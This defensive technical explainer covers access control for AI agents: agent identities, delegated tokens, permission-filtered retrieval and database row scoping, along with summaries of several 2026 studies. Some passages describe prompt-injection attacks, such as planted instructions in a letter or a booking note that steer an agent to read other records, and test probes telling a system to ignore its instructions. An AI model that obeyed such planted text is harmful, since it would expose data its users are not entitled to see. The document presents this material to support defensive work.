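Scoping depends on administrators making good choices, but Entra adds some limits that they can't override. Microsoft blocks agents from holding certain powerful roles, including Global Administrator and User Administrator. It also blocks some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface to its directory, mail and files. An agent can have `User.Read.All`, which lets it read every employee's profile and might be needed to draw an organisation chart, but not `User.ReadWrite.All`, which would let it control every account.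 Microsoft's preview documentation has a longer list of blocked permissions, including those to read all files, all SharePoint sites and all chats.

Entra limits which permissions an agent identity can have, but those limits are narrow. In June 2026, Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services, and Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9%. Compass Security classified six of the allowed permissions as dangerous. For instance, Entra blocks `Application.ReadWrite.All` but allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also permits sensitive changes to applications. Compass Security found no limits on roles for Azure resources, so an agent could become an Owner, with full control of whatever the role covers.

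Many of the 944 permissions are probably harmless, and the count is a poor measure of how much an agent could do. Microsoft also expects to change its list over time. But a company can't assume that a permission is safe just because Entra accepts it. Microsoft's list of roles that agents may hold includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which are far too broad for a job like the complaints report.

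Permissions that an agent inherits from its blueprint are harder to review. Compass Security found that they don't appear when an administrator inspects the agent identity, so a reviewer also has to check the blueprint. One setting passes on every permission the blueprint receives for a service, including any that an administrator adds later. Microsoft advises starting with a written list of essential permissions instead.

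### Jobs that suit the agent's own identity

Microsoft recommends an agent's own identity for background work, with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, and the user's identity for data that belongs to users. The choice depends on who will see the result. An agent's own identity is enough when everyone who receives its output may see everything it can read:

**agent's readable data ⊆ permissions of every recipient**

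The symbol ⊆ means the first set is contained in the second. Reference data usually meets this condition. If every employee may read the product catalogue, the holiday calendar and the travel policy, an agent limited to those three can answer any employee's questions without checking who asked.

Scheduled jobs and fixed reports can also meet this condition, because the company knows the recipients in advance. The head of support is allowed to see every complaint, so the nightly job can't show her anything she isn't entitled to see. But the condition can stop holding without any change to the agent. If she adds an outside contractor to the mailing list, the contractor's permissions matter too. Whoever owns the identity should therefore review the recipients along with the identity's permissions.

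A fixed report can also make wider data safe to share. Touw (2026) objects in *Beyond the Prompt* that an agent running only with a user's identity can't calculate company-wide figures if that user may see only one department's rows. A scheduled job with its own identity can calculate them and store only the totals for employees to read. The condition then applies to the stored totals instead of the underlying rows, provided that ordinary software controls what the job stores. If the model writes free text into the report, a planted instruction could make it include individual records. The totals also need checking, because the average salary of a one-person team is that person's salary.

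### When the agent becomes a way around permissions

An agent may have broader access than the people who send it requests. Unless some component reapplies the requester's permissions, anyone allowed to talk to the agent can obtain whatever it can read. The nightly report agent could develop this problem within an afternoon if someone connected it to the company chat so that colleagues could ask follow-up questions.

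Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a test payroll service that had three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading everyone's and changing salaries. Charlie, an engineer, was entitled only to the first scope; Alice, who plans pay, to the first two; and Bob, who runs finance, to all three. Each made three increasingly broad requests through an assistant. Okta first registered the assistant as an ordinary service application that exchanged the user's token for a new one. It then gave the assistant its own identity in the company directory and had the server check both the user's entitlements and the assistant's.

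When the assistant ran as a service application, it received every scope it asked for. Charlie's token let it read all salaries and, on the broadest request, change them. Alice's token also let it change them. When the server checked both sets of permissions, it refused those three requests and granted the other six. Bob correctly received everything under both arrangements.

Charlie's over-broad token also named him correctly as the user. Including a user's identity doesn't help unless some component checks the request against what that user may do. Okta sells the second arrangement and blames the result on registering agents as service applications. But an authorization server's policy for token exchanges could include the user's entitlements. The test failure came from the missing check, and a company could make the same mistake with an agent that has its own directory identity.

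Microsoft likewise warns developers not to use a backend identity to bypass user permissions. An interactive agent can keep its own account if the authorization server, the data system or the component that builds the query also applies the requester's permissions.

### Choosing among several departmental accounts

Some companies try a design halfway between one shared account and individual permissions. They create a read-only account for each department, such as `AI_FINANCE_READ`, and the application picks which one to use for each request. Touw describes applications that choose the account by evaluating the user's prompt.

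If the model makes that choice, the separation adds no protection against an attacker. A planted instruction can lead it to select a more powerful account, so the agent's reach is everything that any of the accounts can read:

**reach = finance account ∪ personnel account ∪ support account**

Giving the agent a separate account for each department works better when ordinary software chooses the account from the signed-in user's department and the model can't affect the choice. A support employee's request then reaches only the support account's data, whatever the prompt contains. However, the application still holds the credentials for all the accounts, so someone who takes it over can use any of them.

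Even with a safe choice of account, everyone in a department gets the same access, so a new recruit in finance would see the same rows as the finance director. Separate accounts for each level of seniority and each region would allow finer distinctions, but twelve departments, four levels and five regions make 240 accounts, each with permissions to maintain. The database log also records only the account name, so an investigator has to rely on the application's own log to find out which user made a request.

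Departmental accounts are therefore reasonable for data that everyone in the department may read, such as handbooks, but they are a poor substitute for individual permissions on complaint or salary records.

Touw is chief technology officer of Immuta, which sells an alternative. His preferred design identifies both the agent and the user, and creates a temporary database role for each task. He describes it as a "union" of the two identities, with an intersection as a later refinement. If a union of identities means a union of permissions, a junior employee could obtain whatever the agent can read. Only an intersection, which limits access to what both the agent and the user may read, prevents that, so a company considering such a product should ask which of the two it enforces.

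### Narrowing the authority passed to sub-agents

An agent may delegate parts of its work to other agents. For example, the complaints assistant might send a letter in Portuguese to a translation agent. The assistant should give the translation agent a token that permits reading only complaint 1183 and expires after a few minutes. Passing on the assistant's own token would be simpler, but the translation agent could then read every complaint the assistant can, and an instruction planted in the letter could make it do so.

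Dantuluri and Sundi examined how well existing tools support this. Their threat model assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes, while the identity service and the components that check permissions remain trustworthy. They consider four threats:

- an agent that misuses its legitimate authority on an attacker's behalf (the confused deputy);
- a stolen token that an attacker uses from elsewhere;
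- an agent that obtains permissions its task doesn't need;
- a compromised sub-agent whose permissions are broader than its task.

Dantuluri and Sundi derived eight requirements from these, then used them to assess the defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, and MCP's July 2026 authorization specification. None of the toolkits met any requirement by default. The MCP specification fully met one and partly met five. The table also shows which existing standards meet each requirement directly, according to Dantuluri and Sundi. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats in which a holder can add restrictions but can't remove any.

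| Requirement | MCP's default | Standards that meet it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | Partial | OAuth Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Only narrow authority at each handover | Absent | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Bind tokens to the workload | Partial | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Use short-lived credentials | Present | OAuth 2.1, OAuth Token Exchange, SPIFFE, others |
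| Rotate keys automatically | Partial | SPIFFE |
| Revoke authority promptly | Partial | None |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | Absent | None |
| Enforce decisions outside the model | Partial | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

For their comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and relied on the written specification for MCP. They acknowledge that none of the toolkits is presented as an authorization system. The result is best read as a warning that developers who install one of them still have to build the access controls.

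They then built a broker, a small program that sits between agents and tools. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the subtask, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token without calling a model. Each new token can keep or remove the previous token's permissions but can't add any, so a chain of agents can't gain more authority than the first agent had.

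Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when the first agent's broad token was passed to it unchanged, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. In a separate test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A broker running as a network service would take longer, though probably far less time than a model needs to respond.

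The ratio of 8,100 to 1.5 mostly reflects how Dantuluri and Sundi built the test. The setting was synthetic, the broad token covered every action by design, and 1.5 was the average size of the delegated subtask. An environment twice as large would have doubled the ratio. They emphasise the more useful finding, that a sub-agent's reach under the broker depends on its task and doesn't grow with the company's systems. They haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the toolkits. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code for others to check.

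Narrower tokens leave two problems unsolved. First, a sub-agent can still misuse the access its subtask requires. A translation agent, for example, can return a false translation. Second, some component has to decide what access each subtask needs. If the first agent's model decides, an attacker who controls that model can give a sub-agent all of the first agent's access, but no more than that. Fixed limits for each kind of sub-agent prevent this. For example, the translation agent might be limited to one document at a time, whatever the first agent requests for it.

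## Filtering documents by permission during search

Suppose the account manager now asks why customer 4471 is unhappy. The answer is spread across letters, call notes and internal memos rather than held in a database field, so the assistant has to search documents.

Many document searches compare meanings. A program cuts each document into chunks, which are passages of up to a few hundred words, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. The search turns the question into a vector too and returns the few chunks whose vectors are closest to it. The application then adds those chunks to the language model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

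The identity of the person asking plays no part in that calculation. If the company's lawyers have written a memo about dropping customer 4471, it may match the question better than any letter the account manager may read, and the search will rank it first. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the "relevance-authorization gap" and point out that keyword search has it as well. In their definition, a secure search returns a document only if it passes two tests:

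**relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit**

Here q is the question, d the document, u the user, θ the minimum relevance, and P the company's access policy. A better embedding model improves only the relevance test.

The index can't apply the second test unless it has the documents' access lists, even if it receives the account manager's identity. The program that fills the index, usually called a connector, often reads the files with an account that can open all of them, and it copies only their text unless a developer makes it copy the access lists too.

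### From the document to the prompt

To apply permissions in a search, a company has to carry them through the whole process:

1. The connector copies each document's tenant and access list and attaches them to every chunk. The chunks of complaint 1183 might carry the tenant "retail" and the groups "support-north" and "legal".
2. When someone changes the permissions on the original, the connector updates every chunk made from it.
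3. When a question arrives, the search service takes the user's identity from the signed-in session and looks up the groups that the user belongs to.
4. The search service limits the results to chunks whose access lists include the user or one of those groups.
5. The application builds the prompt from the permitted chunks only.

The model takes no part in steps 3 and 4. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) likewise argues that people may use AI to help write and review access policies, but that the access decision has to be deterministic and made outside the model. An agent may search ten times while working on one question, and the service has to apply the filter each time.

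Step 1 depends on who assigns the labels. If uploaders can choose their documents' labels, an attacker can plant a document and mark it as readable by everyone. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) treats a filter as safe against forged labels only if the system assigns the labels.

Step 2 takes the most work. A long contract may become 100 chunks, so withdrawing one person's access to it means changing 100 entries. Labelling chunks with groups instead of people reduces this work. When an employee leaves the support team, the company changes one group membership and doesn't need to update the index. The search service must then look up current group memberships, because a cached list would let the employee keep their old access.

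When step 2 is delayed, someone who has just gained access gets incomplete answers until the index is updated, but someone who has lost access can still retrieve documents they should no longer see. With a connector that runs every night, that exposure can last almost 24 hours, so a company should have the source system report removals immediately and leave new grants to the nightly run.

Keeping text, vectors and permissions in one database closes part of the gap, because a single transaction can change all three. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated keeping document details in one table and vectors in another, and found that the two disagreed for an average of 3.54 milliseconds. That is tiny compared with the delay from a nightly schedule. A single database also can't reflect a change made in the file store until the connector copies it over.

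A company can also leave permissions out of the index and look them up when the user asks a question. *RAG Authorization*, a guide to the open-source permission service OpenFGA, describes this approach. After the search returns candidate documents, the application checks them all against the permission service in one batch and adds only the permitted ones to the prompt. The permissions are as current as the service's own records, but filtering after the search can leave the user with too few results.

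Deleting a document needs separate attention because some vector indexes only mark the entry as deleted and keep its vector. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, describes research in which an attacker with access to the index could reconstruct text from these vectors until the operator rebuilt the index.

### Pre-filtering, post-filtering and separate indexes

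A pre-filter applies permissions before or during the search, so forbidden chunks don't take up places in the ranked results. A post-filter removes what the user may not see after the search has ranked everything. The third option is to build a separate index for each tenant or department and search only the ones the user may access.

Post-filtering is the easiest method to add to an existing search, but it can discard nearly every result. Suppose the assistant needs five results, the search fetches 25 to leave a margin, and the account manager may read 2% of the documents in the index. If relevance and permission are independent, an average of 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 results will be readable. The chance that none of the 25 is readable is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, and the chance that at least five are is about 1 in 8,000.

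A search can fetch extra results to make up for those the permission filter removes, but it may need many. If the user may read 2% of the results, the search has to fetch 250 to find five readable ones on average, and about 455 to have a 95% chance of finding at least five. OpenFGA advises fetching two to three times the number wanted. On average, fetching twice as many is enough only if the user may read at least half of the results, and fetching three times as many only if the user may read at least a third.

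Relevance and permission are rarely independent. An account manager mostly asks about her own customers, so she will be allowed to read a higher percentage of the best matches than the 2% average. The percentage can fall below that average in an index shared by many tenants with near-identical contracts and invoices, because other tenants' documents take up many of the top results.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested searches over information an agent had stored earlier and found that a post-filter retrieved exactly as much permitted material as a pre-filter. This result depended on how few items were competing for places. The post-filter examined 20 items, and the test included only eight distracting ones, so the 20 places never ran out. A search with no permission check put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts. Its recall, the share of relevant permitted items among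 the top five results, was also 0.298 lower, presumably because forbidden items took places that permitted ones would have filled. A pre-filter can therefore improve answers as well as protect data.

#### Does post-filtering leak?

A post-filter that runs before the application builds the prompt keeps forbidden text from the model as reliably as a pre-filter does. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, no forbidden item appeared in the 180,000 prompts from the post-filter and two other permission-checked arrangements, or in the 200,000 prompts from the two pre-filtered designs. A filter that runs only on the finished answer is dangerous because the model may already have received forbidden text.

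Liu and colleagues write that fetching first and checking afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries", and they credit this to Namboothiri's review of authorization in RAG systems. In the abstract, Namboothiri argues for settling permission before the search begins but doesn't give the figure. A working post-filter removes forbidden text before it reaches the prompt, so the figure may count forbidden documents among the candidates before filtering, or it may come from a filter placed after the model. A company shouldn't quote it as a leakage rate for post-filtering without seeing the original experiment.

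*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that post-filtering can leak information about hidden data through both response times and the responses themselves.

#### Why a pre-filter can also miss documents

Comparing a question with every vector in a large index is slow, so most vector databases search approximately. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards closer matches. If the search can follow links only to chunks the user may read, it can run out of links before it reaches the best matches. Some databases avoid this by giving each vector extra links. When the user may read only a few thousand chunks, comparing the question with all of them is often simpler. A company choosing a vector database should therefore measure recall with its own permission filter, including for the employees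 with the least access.

Separate indexes for each group avoid the problem, because members may read every chunk in their group's index. But a policy manual that twelve departments may read has to go into twelve indexes, and someone has to update all twelve copies. An employee who belongs to several groups needs several searches and a way to merge the results.

| | Pre-filter | Post-filter | Separate indexes |
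|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage into the prompt | None if the labels are right and every search applies the filter | None if the check is right and runs before the prompt | None if ordinary software picks the index from the user's session |
| Completeness | Good where the database supports filtered search well | Poor when the user may read only a small share | Good within each index |
| Speed | Small added cost | Wasted effort on forbidden results | Fast for one index, slower for several |
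| Upkeep | Change every chunk's label when permissions change | Little, if it checks live permissions | Update every copy of a shared document |

A search service can also combine these methods by pre-filtering on the labels in the index and then checking the five or ten remaining documents against live permissions. The pre-filter keeps the results complete, and the live check catches recent removals of access that the index has missed. This adds one batch of lookups to each search. Separate indexes make the most sense for outside customers, who share few documents and whose data must never mix.

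### Arceo and Narsing's experiment

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested permission checks in OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. They created three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. Each tenant's users asked 100 legitimate questions. The researchers also sent 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for an engineering document, and 90 prompt-injection probes. In the injections, they told the system to ignore its instructions, impersonated someone in authority, claimed to be debugging, or tried to manipulate the context.

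They repeated all of this in four configurations, with the loop that runs the model and its tools either in the client application or on the server, and the permission check either on or off. The check compared the user's attributes, such as team and project, with those of the documents and denied access by default.

| Where the agent's loop ran | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response |
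|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 100% | 80.0% | 3.6 s |
| Client | On | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| Server | Off | At least 98% | 62.2% | 7.5 s |
| Server | On | 0% | 0% | 6.4 s |

The leakage rate of 98 to 100% is close to a worst case, not an estimate for everyday questions, because every probe targeted something that another tenant had. In a separate test using artificial vectors, with different tenants' documents made about 95% similar, 52% of unchecked searches leaked.

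Zero leaks in 300 probes is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. The check's design is a better reason for confidence. It applies a fixed rule to labels and does not use the wording of the question, so an injection cannot change its result. When the check was off, most of the successful injection probes worked through ordinary ranking, because another tenant's document was relevant and the search returned it.

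The injection result applies only to documents the user is not allowed to read. As with pass-through, a planted instruction could still cause the agent to misuse anything the user is allowed to read.

#### What the check costs

The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. The call to the authentication server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the right tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the access rule took less than 1. The model's own response took between 3 and 7 seconds through a commercial service and about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own graphics processor, so users wouldn't notice the delay.

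Arceo and Narsing also conclude that the check doesn't reduce the number of questions the system can handle, but their measurements are mixed. At 25 simultaneous requests with the check added, the rate fell from 5.4 to 4.2 questions a second when the loop ran in the client and rose from 2.2 to 2.6 when it ran on the server. Median response times were shorter with the check. Varying delays at the outside model provider probably explain most of this, so the experiment can't detect a small effect on capacity.

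#### How recall fell as the index grew

The vector database in the main experiment, sqlite-vec, can't apply a tenant filter while it searches. OGX therefore fetched five times as many results as it needed and filtered them afterwards. Arceo and Narsing measured recall in the top five as they enlarged the collection:

| Chunks in the index | Recall | Time added by filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
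| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

At 50,000 chunks the system was still fast and leaked nothing, but it found almost none of what the user had asked for. A company that tests only for leaks would pass it. The assistant would then fail to find documents that users know exist, and someone might well try to fix this by giving the assistant broader access.

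In every row, recall equals 100 divided by the number of chunks. Real documents wouldn't follow such an exact rule, so the figures probably reflect how the researchers built the test. But recall also falls in the earlier arithmetic, and a company can expect a similar decline wherever its index grows much faster than the part each user may read.

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, and give them a recall of 1.000 at every size. The set-up they describe uses only sqlite-vec, so that figure is better treated as an expectation than a measurement.

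Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that moving permission checks into the database engine eliminates leakage. But the 0% result came from sqlite-vec with OGX filtering around it, so the experiment shows that a check outside the engine can stop leaks too. Checking inside the engine adds completeness and gives callers less opportunity to skip the check.

### Putting the filter where no caller can skip it

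The permission check stopped every leak even when the agent's loop ran in the client. Arceo and Narsing still prefer to run the loop on the server, because running it in the client is safe only as long as the client calls the checked search. A compromised client could call an unchecked one, alter the tool calls, or carry text from one tenant's conversation into another's. The client might be a program on an employee's laptop, which the company controls much less firmly than its servers. If the loop runs on the server, the client can choose the question but can't change how the search runs.

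Moving the loop to the server added about 3 seconds to a typical response, and under heavy load the client version handled roughly twice as many questions. Arceo and Narsing suggest that streaming the answer would hide some of the delay. They expect most companies to eventually have the server handle permissions, stored conversations and logging while the client assembles the agent.

For document search alone, a company can get most of the protection without moving the agent's loop to the server. It has to make unfiltered search unreachable from the client, so that every request passes through a service that adds the permission filter, and it has to keep the vector database's password from the agent. Moving the whole loop becomes worthwhile when the agent also uses other sensitive tools, because the server can then check those calls too.

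Developers make a related mistake inside the server when they rely on each part of an application to apply the filter separately. Budigi and Sirigiri compared filtering results in application code with filtering rows in the PostgreSQL database as part of the query. They ran 1,000 queries against 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. The application filter leaked data in two queries (0.2%), and the database filter leaked none.

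Liu and colleagues repeat these figures as evidence for filtering in the database. According to the original paper, the 0.2% came from a simulation of bugs in application code, so it depends on how often the simulated bug occurred and doesn't estimate how often real applications leak. The comparison does illustrate a kind of failure that is easy to miss, because a filter that fails in two of 1,000 queries will pass a casual test.

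Budigi and Sirigiri write that nobody can forget the filter in the design they recommend, but in their example the filter is a tenant condition written into the query text, so a developer could leave it out. The guarantee holds only if the company attaches the filter to the table itself, so that the database applies it to every query.

Filtering in the database was also faster in their tests. A search restricted by tenant and category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 when application code combined results from two tables. But both versions ran on PostgreSQL, so the test is weak evidence of how a dedicated vector database would perform.

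### Indexes arranged around permissions

A single index wastes effort on forbidden chunks, and a separate index for every role stores many chunks several times. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, look for an arrangement in between. They describe the waste in a mixed index with an inflation factor:

**λ = chunks in the index ÷ chunks in it that the role may read (rounded up)**

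If a role may read 2,000 of 100,000 chunks, λ is 50. An approximate search typically keeps five to ten candidates per result. At ten per result, a search for five results keeps 50 candidates when the role may read every chunk, but 2,500 (50 × λ) when it may read only 2,000.

Their method, called VEDA, first divides the chunks into blocks by exactly which roles may read them. In the complaints example, there is one block for chunks that only support may read, one for those that only legal may read, and one for those open to both. VEDA then rearranges the blocks within a storage limit that the company sets. It can copy a block into another whose readers may all see it, which uses extra storage but keeps the combined block free of forbidden chunks. It can also merge two blocks, which needs no extra storage but may mix in chunks that some roles can't read. Large blocks get an HNSW index, and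 the search scans small ones without an index.

The search begins with the groups that contain only permitted chunks. It then checks the mixed groups, looking deeper in one only if its best candidates are closer to the question than the results already found. In Han and colleagues' small example with three roles, a full set of separate indexes takes 1.5 times the storage of a single index, and selective copying takes 1.2 times.

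In tests on three datasets, with each question coming from a single role, VEDA was 2.24 to 5.60 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.69 to 42.61 times as fast as HoneyBee, two earlier ways of dividing an index. A simpler variant, EffVEDA, was somewhat slower than VEDA at answering questions, but it divided a standard set of a million vectors in under 4 seconds, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA.

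These measurements cover only speed. The mixed groups still contain forbidden chunks, so the search still needs a permission filter. The method also assumes a small and fairly stable set of roles. If employees share documents with named colleagues, nearly every document may have its own combination of readers, and the blocks become too small to be useful. Han and colleagues add that a single index with a post-filter takes less computation for someone who is allowed to read most of the collection. A company with a few departments and millions of chunks might benefit from access-aware indexing, but one with 20,000 documents probably doesn't need it.

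#### Building permissions into the vectors

Some researchers have tried to do without labels by changing the vectors themselves. A trusted server keeps a secret transformation for each access policy and applies it to the vectors of both the documents under that policy and the questions from users who hold that policy. Only documents under the user's policy then look similar to the question.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) gives conditions under which marking vectors by policy is guaranteed to separate two policies. In one version of the method, the server attaches a marker of strength M to each vector, and the markers of different policies are at right angles. Ignoring a shared scaling factor, two vectors have a similarity of at least M² − 1 if they are under the same policy and at most 1 if they are under different policies. Every document under the user's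 policy therefore ranks above every other document if M² is greater than 2.

This guarantees the order of the results but doesn't remove any. If the search has to return five chunks and only three exist under the user's policy, the other two will come from other policies unless a filter drops them. Nouyep and colleagues also found that an attacker with a few hundred examples of original vectors and their transformed versions could recover the original vectors. With more examples, the attacker could forge questions that the index would accept as coming from another policy. They assume a strong attacker, a legitimate user who colludes with the company that hosts the database. Even so, the method can only supplement an ordinary permission filter, not replace it.

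### Searches that follow links between documents

Some systems extend a vector search with a knowledge graph, which links documents through the people, companies and products they mention. This helps answer questions that draw on several documents, but it can also let the search bypass the permission filter.

Suppose the search finds a complaint that the account manager is allowed to read, and it names a courier firm. The graph links the firm to every other document that mentions it, including a confidential memo from the legal department. The system follows the link and adds the memo to the prompt, even though the filter checked only the complaint.

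Thornton measured this with 1,000 artificial documents belonging to four tenants. The filtered vector search alone leaked nothing in 500 queries. When the system also followed links, 334 of 350 ordinary questions (95.4%) brought in forbidden material, with an average of 16 forbidden items among about 110 in the prompt. Names that the tenants had in common were enough to cause these leaks, without anyone planting anything.

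The rate was lower on real documents. Following links leaked data in 69.5% of queries on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and in 8.5% of queries on annual reports from 20 companies. Thornton assigned the tenants and secrecy levels in both collections, for example by using Enron's departments and keywords in the emails, so the percentages depend on those choices as well as on how many names the documents share.

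In all three collections, the leaks occurred exactly two steps from a permitted chunk, with one step to a shared name and another to the forbidden document. Checking the tenant and secrecy level of every item reached through links reduced leakage to zero, and the median search time hardly changed (26.7 milliseconds without the check and 26.5 with it). The check also removed the entries for the shared names, which belonged to no tenant, but still left about 56 permitted items in the prompt, compared with 10 from vector search alone.

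Besides using a graph, an application may add text after a filtered search by fetching the paragraphs around a match, opening a linked page or reusing a stored result. Each of these steps needs its own permission check. For instance, a result stored for the head of support may contain chunks that the account manager isn't allowed to read.

### Missing and wrong labels

All of these methods depend on correct labels. Arceo and Narsing say their guarantee assumes that the login system assigns each user to the right tenant, that each document's recorded owner is correct and can't change, and that the database applies the filter correctly. Their test used a simple stand-in for the login system and clean labels, so it can't show what happens when either is wrong.

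Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked restricted documents before the search, using a collection of 192 documents. The filter worked when the labels were complete. They then deleted 12.5% of the labels and let the filter treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The models again copied restricted passages word for word, in 9.4 to 12.5% of cases, which is close to the share of missing labels.

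The rule for missing labels made that leak possible. If the filter refuses unlabelled chunks, the same error causes missing search results, which are a nuisance but don't expose anything. The connector should also report how many chunks it has refused. Otherwise someone who finds the search incomplete may be tempted to switch the rule off.

Refusing unlabelled chunks doesn't protect against wrong labels. The survey describes defences for graph searches as "vulnerable" when 5 to 10% of labels are randomly wrong, citing Thornton. In summarising the test, however, Thornton reports that leakage stayed at zero with up to 5% of the secrecy levels wrong, because the tenant filter provided most of the protection and the test left the tenant labels intact. Forging up to 10% of the labels didn't defeat the check either.

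Neither version is a good guide to how many errors a company can tolerate, because one wrong label on a salary file can do more harm than hundreds on lunch menus. A tenant filter can't protect a confidential document mislabeled as public from other users in the same tenant, since they all pass the check. A company should therefore verify the labels on its most sensitive collections individually, and keep a collection out of the index if it can't.

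Using a model to judge who may see a passage can be less accurate than using a fixed filter. Liu and colleagues report that ARBITER, an AI filter based on users' roles, scored 0.89 on a measure that combines wrongly blocked and wrongly admitted requests (1 is perfect), while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. A model could still help by flagging documents whose labels look too permissive, as long as a person confirms each change and the search keeps using the fixed rule.

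Finally, a permission label can match the original document's setting and still be wrong, as when someone shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake. The connector can hold back documents that are shared very widely and show signs of sensitive content, such as bank details, until their owners confirm the setting. If the setting is wrong, the owner should correct it in the original, because the connector will overwrite a correction made only in the index the next time it copies the file.

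## Fixing the scope of database queries outside the model

A database table usually has a column recording whom each row belongs to, such as a customer or a branch, so it needs less labelling than a collection of documents. Filtering on that column is easy, but it is harder to make sure that the model doesn't choose the filter value.

Suppose a company keeps the bookings of all its hotels in one database and gives its managers an assistant. A common design for the assistant's tool is `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. The model fills in the hotel's number, the server checks that the signed-in manager is entitled to that hotel, and the database returns the bookings. Ordinary web applications often work this way.

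### Why checking the user's entitlement is not enough

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the design is safe for ordinary software. The code determines which hotel the program requests, so an attacker would have to change the code or steal a credential. When a model fills in the hotel argument instead, any text in its context can influence the choice.

Say a regional manager is responsible for three hotels and asks about late arrivals at one of them. A guest's note on a booking tells the assistant to fetch the other two hotels' bookings as well. The server checks each hotel number, finds that the manager is entitled to it, and returns the rows. Every component has worked as designed, but the agent's reach is much wider than the task:

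**reach = bookings of every hotel the user is entitled to**

User-context pass-through doesn't help here, because the manager is allowed to read all three hotels' bookings. The entitlement check is enough for a receptionist who works at one hotel. It is weakest for regional managers, support staff and administrators, whose permissions cover many hotels while each task usually concerns one. Baig and colleagues call the model a "stochastic" version of the confused deputy, because the same input can produce different choices. Testing can therefore estimate how often the model chooses wrongly, but it can't rule out wrong choices.

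### Taking the choice away from the model

The alternative is to fix the hotel before the model writes anything:

1. **Remove the argument.** The tool becomes `get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)`. The model can still choose dates, but no call can name a hotel.
2. **Take the scope from a signed credential.** The server verifies the signature on the user's token and reads the permitted hotels from it. It ignores hotels or users named anywhere else in the request, and the gateway strips out identity headers that a client has added.
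3. **Narrow the scope to the task.** The manager picks a hotel from a menu in the application, and the authorization server issues a token for that hotel only.
4. **Apply the scope below the tool**, so that a tool can't send a query without it.
5. **Apply it to every table in the query**, including those that the query joins to the main one.

Step 3 restricts the agent further than Baig and colleagues, who argue for confining it to the hotels in the user's token. If the token covers three hotels, a tool with no hotel argument could return rows from all three. Their design lets an earlier tool list the permitted hotels and has the server check the selection. But if the model makes that selection, the agent can still reach all three. The manager has to make it, through a part of the application that the agent can't operate.

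Step 2 depends on reading the token carefully. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their program accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic, and converted them to ordinary numbers. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore give access to the same hotel. The program now accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and refuses a malformed grant instead of skipping it.

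Step 5 is easy to miss because a booking at one hotel may link to a guest record that another hotel created, and a filter on the bookings table doesn't restrict the guest table. In the production database that Baig and colleagues audited, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one hotel's data to another's at least once. The worst link crossed in 15.72% of rows, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a developer can't judge the risk from the table's name.

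Some products already support steps 1 and 2. Google's *AuthServices*, part of the documentation for its database tools for agents, describes "authenticated parameters". The query has a placeholder for the user, which the server fills from the user's verified ID token. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* gives an example that sets both the user and the tenant this way. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl* strongly recommends such parameters for queries written by a model because the model can't see their values, though it matters more that the server supplies them.

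### Three places to apply the scope

#### Row-level security

With row-level security, an administrator attaches a rule to the table. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives this example, which lets each manager see only their own accounts:

```sql
CREATE POLICY account_managers ON accounts TO managers
    USING (manager = current_user);
```

The database applies the condition no matter how the query is written. Microsoft's *Row-level security*, which covers SQL Server, describes the effect as equivalent to adding a WHERE clause, the part of a query that selects rows. If an administrator turns on row-level security in PostgreSQL without writing a rule, ordinary users see no rows.

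Several details can undo the protection:

- **Exempt accounts.** In PostgreSQL, superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always skip the rules, and a table's owner normally does too. The agent's login should be none of these. SQL Server applies the rules to owners, but a database owner can change them.
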